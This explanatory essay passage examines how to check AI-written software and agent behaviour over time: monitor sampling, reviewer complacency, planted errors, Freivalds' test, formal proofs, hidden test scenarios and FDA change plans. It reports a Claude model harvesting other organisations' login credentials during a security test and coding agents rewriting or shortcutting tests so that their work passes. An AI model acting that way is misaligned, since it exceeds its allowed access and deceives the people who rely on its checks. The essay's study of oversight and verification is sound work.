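How Anthropic chooses the 50 transcripts also matters more than the tiny percentage they represent. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, a second automated stage filters out false alarms before people see anything, so the 50 are the cases the monitors rated worst. Reviewing these cases is a sensible way to find trouble, since 50 random transcripts would almost certainly miss anything rare. But it provides no estimate of how much trouble the monitors fail to flag. A random sample would at least set a limit. If all 50 were harmless, the rule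 of three would put the share of harmful transcripts below 6%, though that would still allow three million a week.

The monitors did not read everything either. The blog reports that they checked only 0.02% of some kinds of traffic. That figure may be out of date, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published later that month, announced an expansion of monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

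One incident shows how a large review can miss a rare event. In January 2026, during a badly configured security test, a Claude model collected login details from other organisations' real systems. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times*, reports that Anthropic first reviewed 141,000 transcripts of security tests and missed the incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company found it only in August, after an automated search of 481 million transcripts had flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. It is unclear from either account whether the first 141,000 included the relevant transcript, so Anthropic may have overlooked it or searched in the wrong place.

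OpenAI's rate appears to be higher. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of transcripts from its coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 raised alerts serious enough to go to its safety and security teams. This matches Pistillo and colleagues' estimate of 0.001% to 0.01%. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, so the rate for ordinary work was lower.

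OpenAI also says that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so a monitor could catch all of those cases and still miss misbehaviour that people find hard to see.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a better test, which is to plant faults throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airports already do something similar by showing images of fake weapons on baggage scanner screens. Apollo has run such tests on monitors made by Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

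### How long a sample stays valid

An invoice that the clerk has checked properly stays checked, whatever happens to the business later. What expires is the conclusion about invoices that nobody checked. How soon it expires depends on what the company sampled and what then changed:

| What the company checked | What it can still conclude after a change | When it needs a new sample |
|---|---|---|
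| A random sample of one month's invoices | The error rate for that month | Before it says anything about invoices from changed code, a new mix or new tax rules |
| Samples sorted by type of invoice | The error rate for each familiar type, if the code and the right answers are the same | When a new type appears, or when invoices within a type become harder |
| Code changes that an engineer read | Those lines did what they should at the time | When someone changes the lines, what they depend on or what they must do |
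| Planted errors that the clerk looked for | How well that clerk finds that kind of error | When the reviewer, the tools or the likely errors change |

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while the mix of questions and both AI models stay the same. If the experts need two months to check enough answers and the vendor replaces a model every three months, each round of checks lets the company use unreviewed answers for one month.

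A sample can become too small even if the error rate stays the same. If the company in Lijo's example starts working for larger clients and a missed fault takes up 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the number of clean audits it needs rises from 352 to about 3,600. The earlier audits are still evidence, but they no longer justify releasing drafts unchecked.

A sample taken before a fraudster arrives is useless as evidence about his orders. A new random sample will include them, but only in proportion to their number, so hired testers still provide better evidence about attacks.

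The great advantage of a spot check over a track record is that the company can renew it soon after a change. If the coding agent updates the billing service every week, the clerk can check 300 random invoices from each new version, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. If all 300 are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the new version's error rate is below 1%. That could still mean up to 25 wrong invoices a week at the present volume of about 2,500, and up to 2,500 wrong invoices a week after the company's expansion to 250,000.

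## Does a good record make people check less carefully?

A clerk who checks 300 invoices from every new version of a system may find nothing wrong for months. By then the clerk may be checking less thoroughly, without anyone having decided that they should. Thoughtworks' *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024) warns that a few good experiences with a coding assistant tempt people to be less vigilant, though this is a consultancy's opinion rather than a measured result.

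Checking less can be reasonable when errors have become too rare to be worth looking for. *Complacency* means checking less than the risk warrants, or looking at an error without noticing it.

### Forty people and a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the people were supposed to catch. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

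After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed consistently were substantially worse at catching its misses than people whose routine's performance kept changing. This suggests that people stop watching a machine once it becomes predictable. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a good record, because some of the consistent routines were consistently poor.

The effect also depended on how busy people were. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. A clerk who only checks invoices may therefore stay alert, while an engineer who approves an agent's changes between other jobs is more like the people flying the simulator.

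### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in *Nature* in which people searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Wolfe and several colleagues concluded in 2007 that people had become more willing to answer "no", not worse at telling tools from other objects. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found a less worrying explanation for some of the misses. People had got used to answering quickly and often knew at once that they had made a mistake. When the researchers let them correct their last answer, they caught many of the tools they had missed.

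Comparing the figures on an invoice differs from searching a picture, so these percentages may not apply to the clerk. But the billing service's errors could easily be rarer than one in a hundred. If the clerk missed 30% of them, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 clean checks would be 1.4%, not 1%.

### Dangerous commands that testers approved

Anthropic has run a much larger experiment on people supervising a coding agent. Claude Code has traditionally asked for permission before running a command on the user's computer. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. It changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command could not run.

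Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Complacency after a run of harmless requests could explain the decline, but so could tiredness or boredom. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. They were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it benefits if human checking looks poor. Even so, a catch rate of one in seven is low enough that testers could be much more careful on their own projects and still miss many harmful requests.

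Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than errors, but they show that people will say no when a decision seems worth thinking about.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

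Many users eventually stop answering requests for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic thinks these users still supervise the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of approving every step. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, says that they don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but the increase was only about four turns in a hundred.

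There are other explanations for the increase, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also start with settings that require approval for every action, so they have less need to interrupt. Not every interruption is a form of checking. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to give corrections or missing information in only about 3% of turns.

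*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using sessions that programmers on public projects agreed to share. The programmers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Far more often, they let it finish and then objected, as they did after about 46% of prompts. They were not passive even when the agent wrote practically all the code, since they objected about as often.

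However, commits written almost entirely by an agent added 0.47 security warnings per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The two groups may have been working on different kinds of software, which could explain part of the gap. But people mostly object to problems they can see, and a flaw like the one in the Lovable databases doesn't show on the screen.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands makes the move to automatic approval look less reckless. If people who approve every step catch only about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little protection by stopping. But the experiment did not test whether people who only watch would catch more.

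### When each success relaxes the rules

Organisations can become complacent too. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, which the design was not supposed to allow. Because the shuttle returned safely each time, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and then judged later damage by the new standard. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, and it is what Willison fears in his own work.

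In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not think they were breaking any rules, which makes the problem hard for insiders to notice. The record they relied on also came entirely from launches in warmer weather, and cold makes the seals less flexible.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies let language models take consequential actions based on untrusted text, find that it usually goes well, and gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger was writing about models that attackers can trick with hidden instructions, but a team that stops reading its coding agent's changes is reasoning the same way.

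Suppose the billing company requires a second engineer to read every change, and one change in 50 contains a serious fault that the engineer would catch. In a busy month, the company skips this review for 30 changes. There is a 55% chance that none of them contains such a fault, even though the rule is worth having. Even if one does, the fault may not cause trouble for months. A good month is therefore very weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

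Some rules are unnecessary, and a company that never dropped any would waste a lot of time. To find out whether a rule is needed, it could have someone read the 30 changes afterwards and count the faults.

### Twice as much code to review

People may also check less because they have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes submitted for approval. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

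The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the extra work was approving pull requests without comment. If all these figures start from the same months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

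This looks more like overload than misplaced trust in AI. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The company also chose to let some changes through with only automated review.

The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change decreased slightly. Bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes more often than new features did. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that there was no harm, because such counts miss faults that nobody has found yet. The acceptance rate is also a weaker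 measure of quality when review becomes more lenient.

Studies of open-source projects disagree about how often people skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost no changes unreviewed, whether agents or people wrote them, and that unreviewed merges of agents' work are becoming less common. Projects that did skip reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they chose what to review based on risk. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies counted, since a few very large projects can dominate a total but not an average across projects.

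Evidence on how much reviewers discuss changes is just as unclear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human changes. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew.

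### How weaker checking improves the record

A company often learns about failures from the people who check the system's work, so when they check less carefully, the record improves even if the system doesn't. Suppose an agent attempts dangerous commands at the same rate all day. If its users catch 17% of them at first and 5% later, as in Anthropic's experiment, the number they catch falls by about 70%. Anyone who looked only at the log of caught commands would conclude that the agent had become much safer.

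The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose 1 in 300 is wrong and a clerk checks 300 a week. At first the clerk notices 90% of the errors and records about nine over ten weeks. Later the clerk notices only 30% and records about three over the same length of time. The manager sees that recorded errors have fallen by two thirds and cuts the number of invoices checked to 100 a week. Over the next ten weeks, the clerk will find one error on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none.

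If the clerk finds no errors, the company has 1,000 clean checks, and the rule of three appears to show that fewer than 0.3% of invoices are wrong. The true figure is still 0.33%. Allowing for the 70% of errors that the clerk misses would raise the bound to 1%, but the company doesn't know the clerk misses them.

Customer complaints are a partial safeguard, since they don't depend on the clerk. But customers are least likely to report the errors that cost the company money.

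### Planted errors

If the company plants errors among the invoices, as suggested earlier, it can use the clerk's results to correct the record:

real errors in the sample ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

If the clerk finds 6 of 20 planted errors and 2 real ones, the sample probably contained about seven real errors. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the clerk's true catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. That uncertainty alone puts the number of real errors between about 4 and 17. But even a rough estimate would show the manager that recorded errors might be falling because the clerk is missing more errors.

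Planted errors may also keep the clerk alert. In the 2007 experiments, people kept finding rare tools if they had regular short practice periods in which tools were common and they learned immediately whether they were right. If the company added 33 faulty invoices to the clerk's weekly 300, about one in ten would be wrong. At that rate, people in the 2005 experiment missed 16% of the tools, compared with 30% when tools were rarer. Checking the extra invoices would take the clerk about an hour and 40 minutes a week.

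This is a guess based on results with pictures, since Anthropic planted commands to measure how many of them people caught, not to improve people's attention. The planted errors would have to vary, or the clerk would learn to recognise them. They would also have to stay out of real invoices and running software. A clerk who expects errors will probably also raise more false alarms, but each takes only a few minutes.

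### Fewer checks that matter more

Another remedy is to give routine checks to a machine. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026, screens Claude Code's commands automatically. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. (AI reviewers have lapses of their own, as Lijo showed by giving one a false error rate.)

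Adding a person to the automated check would have made little difference, because the testers had caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. A person who relies on auto mode is also like someone monitoring a steady routine in the flight simulator, but with even fewer failures to notice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to running systems themselves. They may review these changes better if they don't have to answer dozens of trivial requests first.

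People also seem to check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, its development stops until they can.

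Such an audit might catch reviewers who only think they understand the code. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Reviewing an agent's change doesn't test understanding in this way, because the code may already run and look convincing. An engineer at the billing company could approve the currency code in good faith and realize they didn't understand it only when the auditor asked how it rounds yen.

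## What evidence still holds after a change?

If the engineer can't explain how the code rounds yen, the company can still compare each yen invoice with the price the customer agreed to pay. This check works as well on the first yen invoice as on the thousandth, whichever model wrote the code and however carefully anyone reviewed it. Because the company checks every invoice, it doesn't have to assume that unchecked invoices resemble checked ones, as it would if it relied on a track record or a random sample. A change can undermine that assumption.

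### Checking an answer without trusting the program

One example of such a check concerns matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an AI-built program multiplies A by B and returns a table C. Repeating the whole calculation to check C would double the work, and a second program might have the same fault.

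In 1977, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that needs much less computation. The user makes a random column r of zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry. The user then calculates B × r, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C × r. The two always agree if C is right, and disagree at least half the time if C is wrong.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50. There are four equally likely columns:

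| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The same thing happens with tables of any size. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of D × r equals d × rⱼ plus an amount that depends only on the other coin tosses. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this entry by d, so whatever the other tosses are, at least one of the two values of rⱼ makes the entry nonzero and exposes the error.

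A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1/2²⁰ chance, or 1 in 1,048,576, of passing 20 independent rounds. Each round takes about three million steps for the large tables, so 20 rounds take about 6% of the work of the original multiplication.

Freivalds' test works for any mix of inputs because its only randomness comes from the user's coin tosses. Its error bound holds even if an attacker chooses A and B and a malicious program produces C, as long as the user tosses the coins after receiving C. The test can't reveal that someone entered the wrong A or B, and it depends on the checking code being correct, though that code is only a few lines long.

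The billing company has no check as elegant, but it can reconcile every invoice with its ledger, which records what it has sold and shipped. A short program could check that each shipment appears on exactly one invoice, that no two invoices share a number, and that each total matches the price the customer accepted. This would catch double charges, missing delivery charges and the thousandfold overcharge. It would also catch the yen defect the first time the service billed ¥500,000 for an accepted price of ¥5,000.

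Reconciliation reliably catches some kinds of error but always misses others. If the service deducts the fraudster's discount twice before it shows him the price, the invoice will match the price he accepted, so the check will pass. To stop him, the company would need another rule, such as a maximum discount for any order. The ledger must also get its figures from a source other than the billing service, or the comparison will only show that the service copied its own figures correctly. If the same coding agent writes both the service and the check, it may put the same misunderstanding into both.

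Many tasks allow no such check. Confirming that a program has found the shortest delivery route may take as much work as finding the route, though confirming that it has sorted a list is easy. Nobody can check a forecast of which customers will pay until the bills fall due. Whether a contract summary leaves out something important is partly a matter of judgment. Some harm doesn't appear in the output, as with the Lovable databases, which returned accurate data to people who should never have received it.

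### Proof for every input

A *formal proof* shows mathematically that code meets its specification for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody has tried. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that write such code, divides the work into the program, the specification and the proof. A separate program, the verifier, checks the proof.

Suppose part of the billing service adds up the lines of an invoice. The proof shows that after i lines, the running total equals the sum of the first i lines. This is true at the start, when both are zero. If it is true after i lines, it is still true after the service adds the next one. It is therefore true at the end, however many lines the invoice has.

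This proof still holds if the mix of orders changes or a fraudster orders odd combinations. If the agent changes the code, someone has to prove it again, but the verifier can check the new proof without waiting for customers to use the service.

However, a proof shows only that code matches its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If it gives every currency two decimal places, or still contains last year's tax rate, code proved to match it would produce wrong invoices. A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the proved code, such as the network, the disk and the verifier.

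In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how such assumptions fail. They studied three human-written systems with computer-checked proofs. Each system runs on several machines, which must keep their data consistent even if one crashes. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for one there. This is impressive because protocols are hard to get right, and even mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Eleven of the bugs involved the *shim layer*, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

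Some of these bugs would appear only after the kinds of change the billing company faces. One system crashed if a machine had been offline and missed more than 500,000 requests. The code that crashed came from a proved program, but the proof didn't cover memory use. In the same system, a customer could insert extra commands into a request by including line breaks. Another system relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a repeated message could replace new data with old.

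The specification of IronFleet, the third system, didn't require it to avoid carrying out a repeated request twice, a gap that would matter to any billing company. IronFleet had code to prevent this, but the specification didn't cover it, so the verifier still accepted the program after the researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that software running on top of IronFleet could provide the protection.

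Three research prototypes can't show how often proved systems fail, and Fonseca and colleagues may have missed other bugs. But their results are a good reason to prove difficult code and then test the assumptions around it. They also suggest testing a specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the verifier rejects it. The billing company could remove the code that rounds yen. If the proof still passed, the specification would not require correct rounding.

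Sometimes engineers prove only the design correct, and programmers or coding agents then write the code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* warns that such code is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but a proof of the design cannot rule out mistakes in code that was never verified.

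#### Can AI write the proofs?

Writing proofs takes experts a lot of time, which is one reason most business software has none. AI models could reduce that time. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could write code that provably met them, using three languages designed for this kind of work. The models received the verifier's error messages and could try again a fixed number of times.

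| Language | Tasks that at least one model solved | Tasks that the best single model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The last column comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which makes clear that the better-known figures combine the successes of all the models. The combined figures are fair for a company that can afford to try several models, because the verifier rejects invalid proofs and the company can keep one that passes. The figure for Lean is low partly because Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of a proof, while in Lean the writer has to supply more of the steps. The tasks also differed between languages.

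The models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate for verification alone in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

The models succeeded on 27% of the Lean tasks, and the verifier rejected their work on the rest. When a model fails this way, the company loses time but doesn't release a hidden mistake, so the builder's record matters much less. But the benchmark gave the models their specifications. If a company lets its agent write the specification too, the agent might leave out a difficult requirement, and the verifier would accept the result.

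### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use a company's systems, checks its agents' code without formal proof or human review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), a co-founder of StrongDM and its chief technology officer, describes a three-person team there whose rules forbid humans to write or review code.

The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A program that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test without doing anything useful. If the tests are stored with the code, an agent can also rewrite a test to match its mistake. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them. An AI model judges the results. The team's overall measure, "satisfaction", is the share of attempts that would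 probably satisfy the user.

The agents' software has to work with outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, so the team built replicas of them. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the replicas without paying fees or reaching usage limits, and can simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. It can collect new evidence within hours of every change to the code.

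If 3,000 independent scenarios ran without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for that mix of scenarios. But the satisfaction score is an average, so a score of 98% could mean that every scenario fails one time in 50, or that one scenario in 50 always fails. A high average is not very reassuring if the scenario that always fails is one where a dismissed employee can still log in.

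Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology both writes the code and judges it. Hiding the scenarios from the agent makes it harder to cheat, but doesn't help if the agent and the judge share a misunderstanding. Suppose the agent gets 1 scenario in 100 wrong, and the judge overlooks a tenth of errors in general. If the judge's oversights are independent of the agent's errors, 1 scenario in 1,000 has an error that the judge misses. If the judge overlooks the same kinds of errors that the agent makes, it misses all of them, and satisfaction is 100%.

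People still write the specifications and choose the scenarios, so the AI does not set its own goals. StrongDM could measure how much the judge misses by having people assess a random sample of attempts. McCarthy doesn't say whether the company does this, or how often the finished software fails. According to the Stanford essay, when the software fails, there may be nobody left who can understand or fix the failure.

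The replicas have a different weakness. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) explains that coding agents built them from the services' public documentation, and that the team required them to work with popular software libraries for connecting to those services. This is a sensible way to reproduce a service's normal behaviour, but it won't reproduce faults that nobody has documented. A replica of Microsoft's email service built this way would not have contained the defect behind the November outage. If the billing company's bank started quoting the yen per 100 units, a replica of its feed would still quote it per unit. The company could send the same requests to the bank and the replica every night and compare the answers. That would reveal the new format, but not how the bank's feed behaves in an emergency.

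### Stress tests and gradual releases

In a *stress test*, engineers deliberately create conditions worse than any the system has met, such as heavy load, a full disk, a clock set to 29 February or a missing exchange rate. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that delivers network messages twice or in the wrong order, interrupts disk writes and reports false errors. Together with some purpose-built test programs, it exposed ten of the eleven shim-layer bugs, missing only the one that involved running out of memory. The researchers built the tool after finding these bugs, so it may be less successful with unfamiliar ones.

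Unlike a stress test, a *staged rollout* tests the system in real conditions, but it limits the harm. The company might send 1% of its invoices through a new version of the service, then 10%, then all of them, and stop if errors appear. If the new version mishandles yen and the company notices at the first stage, about 1% of yen customers will receive a wrong invoice.

The first stage has to include cases affected by the change. If the company starts with home customers because they are the easiest to deal with, it will learn nothing about how the system handles yen. A small stage also reveals little about faults that depend on volume. With the numbering fault from the section on growth, a version handling all million orders a month would produce about 390 duplicates a month, but one handling 1% of them would produce about one every two years. Microsoft's faulty fix had already been through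 a rollout lasting several weeks.

The company can also run a new version in *shadow mode*, where it processes real orders alongside the old version but its results aren't sent to anyone. Engineers examine every invoice on which the two disagree. This is safer than a staged rollout, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the old version can't handle yen, the engineers will also have no correct yen invoices to compare with the new version's.

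Herd and colleagues recommend shadow mode for trained models in safety-critical systems. Their method sorts the results by situation and measures uncertainty separately for each. With their usual settings, the uncertainty after n observations of success or failure is 2/(n + 2), so it falls from 100% with no observations to 9% after 20 and 1% after 198. These figures show where there is too little evidence to judge the model. They are not error rates, since a model that failed all 198 times would also have an uncertainty of 1%.

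### What monitoring misses

After a release, the company can monitor incoming orders and the errors that customers or employees report. It doesn't need to know which invoices are right to monitor the orders. If refunds normally make up 0.05% of invoices, a week with 2,500 invoices should include one or two. If there are 25, the mix has changed, and the company can recalculate its upper bound before anyone finds an error. But monitoring orders would not reveal a tax increase, because customers would place the same orders as before, and it would probably miss ten fraudulent orders among a million.

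The company has to decide how many reported errors in a week should trigger an investigation. Suppose customers report two a week on average, varying at random. If the company investigates at seven or more, it will get a false alarm about once every four years. If the error rate triples, it has a 39% chance of noticing in any given week. Lowering the threshold to five raises that chance to 71%, but causes a false alarm every four or five months.

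These calculations assume that customers report errors promptly. If only a tenth of complaints arrive within a week of the invoice, a new version's first invoices will appear to contain 90% fewer errors than older invoices, even if the new version is no better. A version with three times as many errors would still look 70% better. For a fair comparison, the company should count only complaints that arrive within a week of each invoice, for both versions.

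Sometimes a company never learns whether its software made the right decision. Suppose the software decides which customers may buy on credit. The company will learn which of the accepted customers fail to pay, but not whether the rejected ones would have paid. If the software wrongly started to reject everyone in a new market, the rate of unpaid bills might even fall. The company could find out by accepting a few rejected customers at random, though some of them would probably not pay.

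Checking a random sample of invoices can provide the right answers within days. Getting them is harder in medicine, where a doctor may not learn for years that a program missed a tumour, or may never connect the tumour to the program's error. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore asks manufacturers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as formal adverse events.

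### Agreeing on the retest in advance

That question appears in the FDA's guidance on the more general problem of how to approve a product that will keep changing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require a new application. This is awkward for makers of trained models, who often want to retrain them on new data.

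A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application, describing changes it intends to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a list of specific changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The August 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

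Each change needs its own test, and the manufacturer has to set the standard for passing in advance. The 2024 edition includes these invented examples:

| Device | Change in the plan | What the retest must show | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Significantly fewer false alarms, while detection of real emergencies stays within an agreed margin | Predicting emergencies before they begin |
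| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with more phones and tablets that meet a minimum camera standard | Performance equivalent to the original | Use with thermal cameras, or by patients themselves |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes in X-rays | Retraining, and use with more X-ray machines | Better detection, and equivalent performance on the new machines | Finding collapsed lungs |

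The manufacturer must test each new version on data not used for training, and compare it with both the original device and the previous version. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could each pass a test that allowed a one-point loss, yet lose ten percentage points in total. If a version does not meet the standard, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

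In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for the patients named in the plan, but has to determine the right answers by a different method from the one agreed. The FDA would require a new application, even though the plan included the retraining itself. This strict rule could delay a good update, but without it, manufacturers could make a poor version pass by redefining the right answer after seeing the results.

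Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has gone through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that an updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also compared the two versions in separate groups of patients, so they could see whether results had worsened for one group even if the average had improved.

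Most manufacturers haven't adopted these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December of that year, but RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a study covering 2023 to 2025 that also found that most manufacturers had no plan. Neither finding shows whether devices with plans are safer. The FDA proposes a similar policy for medical devices in general in its draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

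The billing company could write its own plan. Before the company accepts a new currency, an accountant would work out a dozen invoices by hand, and the service would have to match them all. Before order volume grows, the service would have to process a month's expected orders in a day without issuing a duplicate invoice number. If the agent changed the tax calculation, the verifier would have to accept a new proof. If the vendor replaced the model, the new model would have to pass a set of hidden scenarios before changing any code. The company should settle these requirements before it announces a launch date, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept a worse result.

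A plan also needs triggers for changes that the company doesn't choose, such as a new format in the bank's exchange-rate feed. A sudden jump in the average yen invoice could automatically stop billing until someone tested the feed. The FDA's guidance mentions drift in the data as a possible trigger for retraining, and includes a question about whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to an earlier version. The billing company could probably restore last week's code in minutes, but it would still have to correct every wrong invoice it had sent.
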